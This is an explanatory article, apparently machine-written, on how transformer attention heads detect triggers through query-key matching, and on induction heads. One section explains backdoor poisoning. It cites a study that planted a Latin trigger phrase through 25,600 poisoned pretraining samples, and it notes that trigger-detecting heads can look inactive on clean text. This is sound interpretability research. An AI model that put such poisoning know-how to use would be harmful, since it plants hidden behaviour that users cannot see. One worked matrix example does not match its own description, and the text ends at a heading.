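# How attention heads detect triggers: query-key matching and its separation from the triggered output

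## What are queries, keys, values and outputs?

An attention head is a repeated component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. At each position in a text, a head computes how much information to take from that position and each earlier one, then adds a result based on that information to the model's internal state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and the core equations of a head have changed little since. A trigger is a word, phrase or context to which a model has learned to respond in a particular way. Heads are especially important in the study of triggers because a trigger often comes some distance before the text it affects, and only attention moves information between positions.

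### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries or more. The splits can look odd. For example, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model looks up a starting vector for each token in an embedding table. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, this vector has 768 numbers.

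The layers of the model then add to this vector, one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. There is one such vector at every token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. For GPT-2, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$ as an exact sum:

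$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

The first term is the embedding of the token at that position, the second is a vector that encodes the position, and each $\Delta_c(i)$ is what one earlier component added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split any component's input into contributions from specific earlier components. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

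After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the probabilities for the next token. The model makes a prediction at every position, but only the one at the last position is used to generate new text.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works within one position. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which researchers call neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream:

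$$m(x_i) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x_i)$$

In the original transformer, the stream had 512 dimensions and each MLP layer had 2,048 neurons. The same weights apply at every position, and the equation involves only position $i$. The computation at the word "Peace" can depend on the preceding word "Nobel" only if an attention head brings that information over.

### One attention head, step by step

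Call the position a head is writing to the query position, $i$, and a position it may read from a key position, $j$. In a language model that generates text from left to right, $j$ can be $i$ itself or any earlier position, and a mask rules out the later ones. The head has four weight matrices, which training fixes. With the first two it makes a query vector at position $i$ and a key vector at every position $j$:

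$$q_i = W_Q\,x_i \qquad k_j = W_K\,x_j$$

The attention score for the pair is their dot product, scaled down by the square root of the head's dimension:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues divided by the square root because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, so with 64 dimensions the raw scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

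A softmax over the key positions then turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one for each query position (so a key position can gain weight only at the expense of others):

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The other two matrices determine what the head adds. The head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V\,x_j$ at each key position, averages the values using the attention pattern as weights, and maps the average back into the stream with the output matrix:

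$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_V\,x_j$$

A layer has many heads, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. Vaswani and colleagues described the heads' combined output as a stack of all their results multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products, which lets researchers study one head at a time.

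These equations leave out bias terms and layer normalization, a rescaling that most models apply to the stream before each read. Nearly all of the rescaling can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. Wang points out that the exception is one scalar per position, which varies with the input.

### Four matrices, two circuits

Substituting the first equations into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

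and moving $W_O$ inside the sum gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

So the four matrices act only in two pairs. Elhage and colleagues call the query and key matrices the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the output and value matrices the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. The matrix shapes below follow their convention. Other papers, including Wang's, store some of the matrices transposed, which changes how the formulas are written but not what the model computes.

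| Matrix | Shape | In GPT-2 small | Highest possible rank | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 64 × 768 | 64 | stream to query |
| $W_K$ | $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 64 × 768 | 64 | stream to key |
| $W_V$ | $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 64 × 768 | 64 | stream to value |
| $W_O$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ | 768 × 64 | 64 | averaged values back to stream |
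| $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 768 × 768 | 64 | two stream vectors to one score |
| $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 768 × 768 | 64 | stream vector to what the head writes |

The two products have the same shape but do different things. $W_{QK}$ takes two vectors, one from each position, and returns a single number, while $W_{OV}$ takes one vector and returns another of the same size that can be added to the stream. In practice, models keep the matrices in each pair separate because multiplying them out would be very slow. The products are still better for analysis than the separate matrices. Applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys changes each vector but leaves every score the same, so the numbers inside a query vector mean little on their own.

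The rank column shows how narrow each head is. $W_{QK}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but it is the product of two factors with 98,304 numbers between them, and everything it computes passes through 64 dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes the same point about $W_{OV}$, noting that each head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the stream. Because a head's keys have only 64 dimensions, the stream can change in at least 704 independent directions without altering them. The stream can therefore contain information about a trigger that does not affect where a given head attends.

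The score also depends on word order. The original transformer added a position vector to each embedding. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the matrix between $x_i$ and $x_j$ varies with the distance between their positions.

In the second formula, the query position affects the output only through the weight $A_{ij}$. For a given weight, what the head copies from position $j$ depends only on position $j$. Choosing a position and writing its content are therefore separate operations within a single head, although in a deep model one head's output can change the scores of later heads.

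### Triggers, backdoors and a Latin phrase

A trigger is a token, phrase or context whose presence changes the model's behaviour in a learned way. Most triggers are ordinary and not deliberately planted. For example, a paragraph of French makes a model continue in French. A backdoor is a trigger and a response that somebody planted through the training data, and the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Backdoors worry security researchers because the planted response could be insecure code or something worse, and ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger.

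A harmless backdoor works just as well for studying the mechanism. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of French-English models and mixed 25,600 poisoned samples into the pretraining data. Each sample had natural English text, then a certain sequence of three Latin words, then a continuation in French. When given 1,000 new English documents with the Latin phrase inserted, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time.

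Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, argue that any output that depends on a trigger requires the model to detect the trigger sequence, carry a signal through the middle layers and redirect the output at the end. The detection stage makes the model's internal state depend on whether the trigger is present. The response stage turns that state into a changed output, here higher logits for French tokens. The model carries the signal between these two stages, and where exactly one stage ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice.

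Detection and response are stages of the whole model's computation, so they don't generally correspond to the QK and OV circuits, which are parts of a single head. The Latin phrase is nine tokens long, so the model has to gather information about several positions into one place before its state there can reflect the whole phrase, and OV circuits do this gathering. A match between a query and a key changes the attention pattern, but that change affects later layers only through what the head then writes. MLP layers can contribute to either stage.

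### Features and activation patching

A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the vectors it computes on a given input) that represents some interpretable property. Researchers usually assume, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) states, that an activation is a weighted sum of such directions, $a(x) = \sum_n f_n(x)\,\phi_n$, where $\phi_n$ is the direction of feature $n$ and $f_n(x)$ is how strongly the input $x$ has that property. Kulumba and colleagues, for example, get a direction for "French" by averaging the difference between the model's activations on paired French and English sentences. Because $W_K$ is linear, a feature of strength $f$ in the stream adds exactly $f\,W_K\phi$ to the key. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the idea that models represent properties as directions among the field's core hypotheses, and a model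 may not use a direction even if it correlates with a property.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a given internal activation. The researcher saves the activation while running the model on one prompt, then runs the model on a second prompt and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. Any change in the output measures the activation's causal effect. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying a mid-layer state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The result reflects only the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of the second one matters a lot. To study the Latin phrase, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, replaced it with fake Latin phrases of the same length in tokens, so that any effect of the patch would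 depend on that particular phrase and not just on the presence of Latin.

The direction of the patch also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". The second prompt consists of random words. Patching from "Nobel Peace" into the random words tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Of these components, only the neuron is, because the head's output does nothing without the embedding of "Peace". Patching from the random words into "Nobel Peace" tests whether an activation is necessary, and the head, the neuron and both embeddings all are.

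Even in this tiny circuit, the neuron belongs to both stages. Its input weights complete the recognition of the phrase and its output weights produce the response, so patching its activation measures the two together. A real model has thousands of components that could also belong to both stages. When a trigger changes the output, it may therefore be unclear which part of the computation recognised the trigger and which part acted on it.

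## How does a dot product recognise a token?

A head detects a trigger token when the trigger's key gets a much higher attention score than the other keys in the text. The score is a single number, so it doesn't show which properties of the query and key positions produced it. But the score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the stream vector at each position when the other vector is held fixed. A researcher can therefore split both vectors into parts and calculate how much each pair of parts adds to the score.

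### Pairs of features

The parts usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to approximate a stream vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. The sum also includes a constant bias $b$, and it leaves an error $\epsilon_i$ that differs from position to position:

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\,\phi_m + b + \epsilon_i$$

Substituting this into the score at both positions and multiplying out gives

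$$\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;s_{ij} =\;& \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\,f_n(j)\;\phi_m^\top W_{QK}\,\phi_n && \text{(query feature, key feature)}\\
&+ \sum_n f_n(j)\;b^\top W_{QK}\,\phi_n && \text{(bias, key feature)}\\
&+ \sum_m f_m(i)\;\phi_m^\top W_{QK}\,b && \text{(query feature, bias)}\\
&+ b^\top W_{QK}\,b && \text{(bias, bias)}\\
&+ \epsilon_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + (x_i-\epsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\,\epsilon_j && \text{(error)}
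\end{aligned}$$

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls this expansion QK attribution. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) derives the same sum without the error terms, so its version leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Each term in the first line is a product of three numbers. Two are the strengths of the features, which depend on the text. The third, $\phi_m^\top W_{QK}\,\phi_n$, depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it without running the model on any text. Because the strengths multiply, a pair of features contributes to the score only when one is present at the query position and the other at the key position. When the third number is negative, the pair lowers the score.

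If 100 features are active at each position, the first line has 10,000 terms. Kamath and colleagues ranked the terms by size and read off the largest. The layer normalization before each head complicates this slightly because it acts on the whole stream vector, not on individual features. Liu and Deng normalized each feature separately and checked whether this changed which features looked important. Across 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, the average correlation between the rankings with and without normalization ranged from about 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the layer.

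*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) finds the matching directions without a dictionary. For a given query, the method averages the products $q\,k^\top$ over keys that share a chosen property with the query, does the same for keys that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. The main directions of the difference are those in which queries and keys match on that property. In heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that attend to list items of a requested category, such as fruits or animals, each of five categories needed only one direction. Exchanging two tokens' keys within this five-dimensional space moved much of the attention from one token to the other, while exchanging them within a random five-dimensional space had far less effect. Some of the attention did not move, so the head must also use something else.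 The method works only for properties that the researcher thought of beforehand.

### A token or a relation

The second way to split the score needs no features at all. Average a head's queries and keys over a set of texts, and write each one as the mean plus whatever is specific to its position, $q_i = \bar q + \tilde q_i$ and $k_j = \bar k + \tilde k_j$. The dot product then has four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q\cdot\bar k \;+\; \bar q\cdot\tilde k_j \;+\; \tilde q_i\cdot\bar k \;+\; \tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j$$

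| Term | Varies with | Effect on the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| mean query, mean key | nothing | none |
| mean query, specific key | key position | favours certain tokens whatever the query is |
| specific query, mean key | query position | none |
| specific query, specific key | both positions | favours certain pairs of positions |

Two of the terms add the same amount to every score in a row, so they have no effect on the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. Adding $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each softmax fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) uses this to show that removing the constant bias that many models add to their keys changes nothing. *Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks* (2020), a paper on image models, reduces the score to the two remaining terms and calls them unary (mean query with specific key)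 and pairwise (specific query with specific key).

The unary term can detect a token. Suppose a head has 64 dimensions, its mean query has a component of 7 along some direction, and the trigger's key has a component of 8 along it. The product is 56, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ gives a score of 7. If the other tokens' keys have no component in that direction, they score 0. The trigger then scores 7 from every later position, whatever token is there. The pairwise term detects a relation between two positions, such as both containing the same name. Induction heads mostly depend on the pairwise term.

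Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, made this split in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They studied heads that attend from the end of a multiple-choice question to the letter of the correct answer. Over 1,024 prompts, only the pairwise term contained significant information about which letter was correct. The heads attended to almost nothing except the letters, so the researchers guessed that the mean query matches something all the answer labels share. They also reduced the specific parts of the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, which is about what one would expect, since four clusters centred on their mean can span at most three dimensions.

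In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, Kamath and colleagues found by contrast that the query-side bias interacted with "correct answer" features on the key side. Certain heads therefore tended to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. This is compatible with the Chinchilla result, because the heads in Chinchilla attend to letters that come before the answer texts, and a letter's key can't depend on later text. In Haiku, the "correct answer" features were on the answer texts themselves. The choice of texts used to compute the mean query also matters. If they are all multiple-choice prompts, the question format is part of the mean query, while with general text it would be part of the specific query.

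In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers injected concepts into models' activations and tested whether the models reported them. The injection changes both queries and keys, and the change in score splits exactly into a query term and a key term. The two terms were similar in size over the full context, but removing the key term changed the attention pattern 3 to 7 times as much as removing the query term, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). The cancelling terms might also explain this result, because a changed query may shift many scores by similar amounts, and shared shifts have no effect after softmax.

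### Detection is relative

A score of 7 means little until one knows the other scores. If the trigger scores 7 and $n$ other tokens score 0, the trigger's weight is

$$A = \frac{e^7}{e^7 + n}$$

where $e^7$ is about 1,097. Against 100 other tokens this is about 92%, but against 10,000 it is only about 10%, even though the trigger and the weights of the model are the same. To find the score $s$ that holds at least 90%, set $e^s/(e^s+n) \ge 0.9$. This rearranges to $e^s \ge 9n$, so

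$$s \ge \ln(9n)$$

| Other tokens, all scoring 0 | Weight of a trigger scoring 7 | Score needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 52% | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 16.0 |

Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the score needed. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general version, in which $k$ tokens share the high score. Repeating a trigger therefore lowers the score each copy needs. With $k$ copies, a score of about $\ln(9n/k)$ each is enough for them to receive 90% of the attention in total.

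Real distractors don't all score 0, and high scores increase the sum of exponentials more than low scores reduce it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats the scores of irrelevant tokens as random, so the sum of their exponentials is close to $n$ times the average exponential. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that average is about 1.65, and the trigger's share against 100 distractors falls from 92% to about 87%.

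A model can't make its scores large enough to avoid this problem in texts of every length. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves that when a head's weights and inputs are bounded, its attention can't stay concentrated on one token as the text grows without limit. According to *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026), if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no attention weight in a text of $t$ tokens can exceed $e^{2B}/t$. For $B = 7$, this limit drops below 100% only after about 1.2 million tokens, so it matters little at ordinary lengths. The ordinary distractors in the table cause problems in much shorter texts.

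*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to retrieve documents from contexts of around a million tokens to this dilution. One of the remedies it tests multiplies every score by a constant times $\ln N$, where $N$ is the context length. If the constant is chosen to leave scores unchanged at 100 tokens, a trigger that scores 7 at that length would score 14 at 10,000 tokens and receive about 99% of the attention. Sparse alternatives to softmax instead give a weight of exactly zero to tokens that score far enough below the highest score.

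A low weight doesn't always mean detection has failed. If the other tokens' values add up to almost nothing, a head with 10% of its attention on the trigger still writes in the trigger's direction, but more weakly. Later layers may respond to this weak signal. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* notes that layer normalization can sometimes make up for dilution.

Competition also limits what QK attribution explains, because the expansion accounts for one score at a time, while the attention weight depends on every score in the row. Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find the interactions that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Liu and Deng point out that only keys compete. Since query positions don't compete for a key, a single trigger can take 90% of a head's attention at every later position.

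### Where attention rests without a trigger

The weights have to sum to one even when nothing in the text matches. If 100 tokens all score 0, the head gives each of them 1% and writes the average of their values, which could interfere with the rest of the computation. Many heads in trained models instead put most of their attention on a sink, usually the first token in the text. The sink's value vector is unusually small, so the head writes almost nothing. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that, in a 4,096-token sample, a sink dominated the attention averaged over all 28 layers of a conventionally fine-tuned model.

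Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this in a model with one head and one MLP layer. They trained it on random strings in which each character usually depended only on the one before it, with frequencies taken from Shakespeare. Three characters, "t", "e" and the space, were triggers, and the character after a trigger repeated the one before it. At a trigger, the trained head attended to the preceding position, and the paper calls it active. At all other characters it attended to the beginning-of-sequence token, which had the smallest value vector, and the paper calls it dormant. Removing the head ruined the model's copying but did not affect its ordinary predictions.

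The trigger here is at the query position. The sink's key is the same at every step, so the difference comes from the queries: those of ordinary characters score high against the sink and those of the trigger characters don't. A trigger earlier in the text has to outscore the sink. Add a sink that scores 5 to the example with 100 tokens scoring 0. Without the trigger, the sink's share is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+100} \approx 60\%$$

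When a trigger scoring 7 appears, it takes

$$\frac{e^7}{e^7+e^5+100} \approx 82\%$$

and the sink keeps about 11%. If the sink's value is near zero, the head goes from writing very little to writing most of the trigger's value. The cost is a higher threshold. Holding 90% now takes a score of $\ln\big(9(100+e^5)\big)$, or about 7.7 instead of 6.8. Sinks suffer from dilution too, and against 10,000 tokens this one would hold only 1.5%. A sink that keeps a fixed share at every length has the opposite drawback. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues, giving up half of the attention hurts more at a million tokens than at four thousand, because the useful tokens are already getting less.

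To test whether softmax causes the sinks, Guo and colleagues replaced it with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The small model still learned both parts of its task, and no sink formed. They also found a head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Someone who tested this head only on Wikipedia would probably conclude that it does nothing. A head that detects a planted trigger could look just as inactive on clean text.

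### What one head cannot detect

A head with 64 dimensions has a $W_{QK}$ of rank 64 at most, but this doesn't limit it to recognising 64 tokens. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, consider sequences of numbers between 1 and $M$, where the model has to determine for each number whether some number in the sequence adds to it to make a multiple of $M$. They prove that one head with three dimensions can do this for any sequence length, provided that $M$ grows no faster than a power of the length. The score is

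$$s_{ij} = c\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(x_i+x_j)}{M}\right)$$

which is highest only for a correct pair. Their construction includes a blank token that takes the attention when there is no match, much like a sink.

A pair that misses by one scores only about $2\pi^2c/M^2$ less than a correct pair, so the constant $c$ must be large. With $M = 1{,}000$ and 1,000 such near misses, a margin of 9.1 would require a $c$ of about 460,000. Keys of the same length can differ more in higher dimensions (two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.125), so real heads can work with much smaller scores. But the number of dimensions limits how many positions a head can select at once. Sanford and colleagues show that, for a given numerical precision, averaging over any chosen set of $q$ positions requires a number of dimensions roughly proportional to $q$.

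Matching on too many properties can lead to false matches. Lee and colleagues trained small heads to match on two properties at once. When the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them, and parts of one property began to interact with parts of the other. A trigger detector with too few dimensions might also respond to tokens that only resemble the trigger.

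#### Position

The formulas above leave out rotary embeddings, the position-dependent rotation of queries and keys in many newer models. *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the model divides each query and key into pairs of dimensions and rotates pair $r$ by $\theta_r = 10000^{-2r/d}$ radians per position, starting from $r = 0$. The score becomes a sum of waves,

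$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_r a_r \cos\!\big(\theta_r (i-j) + \psi_r\big)$$

where the contents of the query and key determine the amplitudes $a_r$ and the phases $\psi_r$. In a head with 64 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a full turn every 6 tokens or so and the slowest takes about 47,000. Moving a trigger three tokens further away roughly reverses the contribution of the fastest pair. A head that must detect the trigger at any distance therefore has to depend mainly on the slow pairs.

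*LLM Biases* (2026) points out that two identical keys at different distances can get different scores. The mean key's product with the query also varies with distance, so it no longer cancels in the softmax. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings*, argue that mixing content and position in this way hurts performance when a task requires matching on only one of them. Their alternative encoding did far better on a test of that kind and also improved language models with 124 to 774 million parameters.

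Some models rotate only some of each head's query and key dimensions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) studied a head with 64 rotated and 192 unrotated dimensions that finds the matching opening bracket in strings with several bracket types. The matching bracket got the most attention in 17.6% of cases, compared with 15.3% using only the unrotated dimensions and 0.04% using only the rotated ones. Replacing the bracket's key with that of a different bracket type at the same position cut the average attention to that position from 0.18 to 0.06. This head's matching therefore depends mostly on content, although the head is not a very reliable detector.

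#### Pairs but not triples

A score compares one query with one key, so a single head can't directly check a relation among three positions. Sanford and colleagues make this precise with a version of their task in which three numbers must add to a multiple of $M$. A layer with $H$ heads of $m$ dimensions and $p$-bit numbers can't solve it for long sequences of length $N$ if

$$m\,p\,H \le \frac{c\,N}{\log\log N}$$

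for some constant $c$. The proof treats the layer as a channel of limited capacity. What a position receives from the rest of the text has to pass through $H$ heads with $m$ numbers each, and checking for triples can require an amount of information that grows with $N$.

The theorem is about growth, and it probably rules out little at the sizes of real models. For the smallest GPT-2, even with 16-bit numbers, $mpH$ is $64 \times 16 \times 12 = 12{,}288$, while the context is only 1,024 tokens. In training experiments, *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) found that standard attention lagged behind three-way methods on this task even as data and depth increased, though this could reflect how hard the task is to learn rather than what the network can represent. Other designs change the score itself. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) computes scores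 for a query and two keys together, and *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) solves the triple task with two modified heads.

Most triggers are easier to detect than arbitrary triples because their tokens are next to each other. Sanford and colleagues prove that when all three numbers lie within $K$ positions of one another, one layer is enough, with a dimension that grows with $K$ and only logarithmically with the length of the text. The head gathers the neighbouring tokens by position, and the MLP layer checks the combination. The nine tokens of the Latin phrase in the Gaperon models are adjacent, so detecting them doesn't require a three-way score. If only two of the three numbers are adjacent, two layers with one head each are enough. The first layer combines each adjacent pair at a single position, and the second matches the query against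 the result. Induction heads divide the work between two layers in a similar way.

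## How do induction heads match a pattern and copy what followed it?

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies what followed it. If a text contains the tokens A B and later another A, the head raises the logit of B. A can be any token, so the trigger is a relation between two positions (the current token has occurred before) rather than a fixed word. The output also varies, since B is whatever followed A the first time. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in models with two attention layers and no MLP layers, which are small enough for researchers to trace the computation in the weights.

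### One sequence, step by step

A single attention layer can't match a pattern and copy what followed it. In the first layer, a head's score depends only on the two tokens it compares and their positions, so the score for attending to a token can't depend on the token before it. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models instead learn patterns such as "keep … in mind". The QK circuit makes "in" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logit of "mind". Because the two circuits share only the token "keep", a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

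With two layers, a head in the first layer can supply the missing information at B. This previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and its OV circuit adds a transformed copy of that token to the stream. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the embeddings of the two tokens. If the head puts all its attention on the preceding position, the stream at B becomes

$$x_B = e_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,e_A$$

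The second term records that the token before B was A. In the second layer, the induction head makes a query from $e_A$ at the second A. Leaving out position and whatever the previous-token head added at the second A, its score against B is

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;s = e_A^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,e_B \;+\; e_A^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,e_A$$

The first term compares A with B directly, which doesn't help because B could be any token. The second compares the current token with the token before B. This is K-composition, in which an earlier head writes information that a later head reads through its keys. At a position that follows some other token C, the last factor would be $e_C$. The head works if $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens and low scores to all other pairs.

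The softmax then puts most of the attention on B, and the head adds $W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}\,x_B$ to the residual stream at the second A. The unembedding matrix turns this into a higher logit for B.

| Step | Where | Component | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend from B to the A before it | at B | QK circuit, previous-token head | detection |
| Write that the preceding token was A | at B | OV circuit, previous-token head | detection |
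| Match the current token with that record | at the second A | QK circuit, induction head | detection |
| Copy B and raise its logit | at the second A | OV circuit, induction head | response |

Detection therefore includes the earlier head's OV circuit, so QK circuits alone don't explain how the model recognises the pattern. Which token B is hardly affects the match, but it determines what the induction head copies. If there is no earlier A, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token, which acts as a sink, and write almost nothing.

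Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether the shifted key is what one-layer models lack. They changed the architecture so that each key is a learned mixture of the keys at its own position and the previous one. A one-layer model with this change went through the abrupt improvement in training that accompanies induction heads, while an ordinary one-layer model did not.

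In a comment published with that paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how complete this explanation is. He replaced heads' attention in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing each head this recovered. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%. Also allowing matches on two preceding tokens, as in A B C … A B, recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained even in these tiny models.

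GPT-2 seems to have a second way to do the same thing. As Olsson and colleagues describe it, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position vector. The induction head reads this vector through its query (Q-composition), shifts the position forward by one, and attends there. The earlier head does all the token matching, and the induction head only has to match a position. This method needs position vectors in the residual stream, so models that encode position only by rotating queries and keys can't use it.

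### Prefix matching and copying

Researchers test the two halves of an induction head separately. In their original tests, Elhage and colleagues used only the weights. Multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a large matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, whose entries are the effect of each attended token on each logit. An eigenvector of this matrix with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. Mostly positive eigenvalues therefore suggest copying. For the match, they applied the same test to

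$$W_E^\top\,W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,W_E$$

where positive eigenvalues suggest that the head prefers the preceding token to be the same as the current one. When they plotted heads by how positive both sets of eigenvalues were, the induction heads all fell in one extreme corner. The result is partly circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. But strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

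Elhage and colleagues did not consider the test conclusive. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still map a token to a lower logit for itself. For a vocabulary of two tokens, take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A head's OV matrix, which maps each attended token to changes in the output logits, can have positive eigenvalues even if the head doesn't copy every token. For example, a two-token OV matrix can have eigenvalues 1 and 3 even though attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Positive eigenvalues guarantee only that attending to a token raises its own logit on average across tokens, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are each token's effect on its own logit.

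Weights are harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. Random text rules out heads that copy a word merely because it often follows the current one. Their two scores are:

- **Prefix matching**, which depends on the QK circuit. They repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measure the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies.
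- **Copying**, which depends on the OV circuit. They convert the head's output directly into logits, keep only the logits that it raises above the average, and calculate how much of the total increase goes to the attended token. The result is rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

In small models without MLP layers, both scores correlated well with the corresponding eigenvalue measures. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) proposed another measure that requires no text. It is low for heads whose attention scores depend little on rotary position encoding. It should therefore be low for induction heads, which have to match content at any distance. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, its rank correlation with the induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all had low values, but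 so did many other heads.

#### Does the copying score pick out induction heads?

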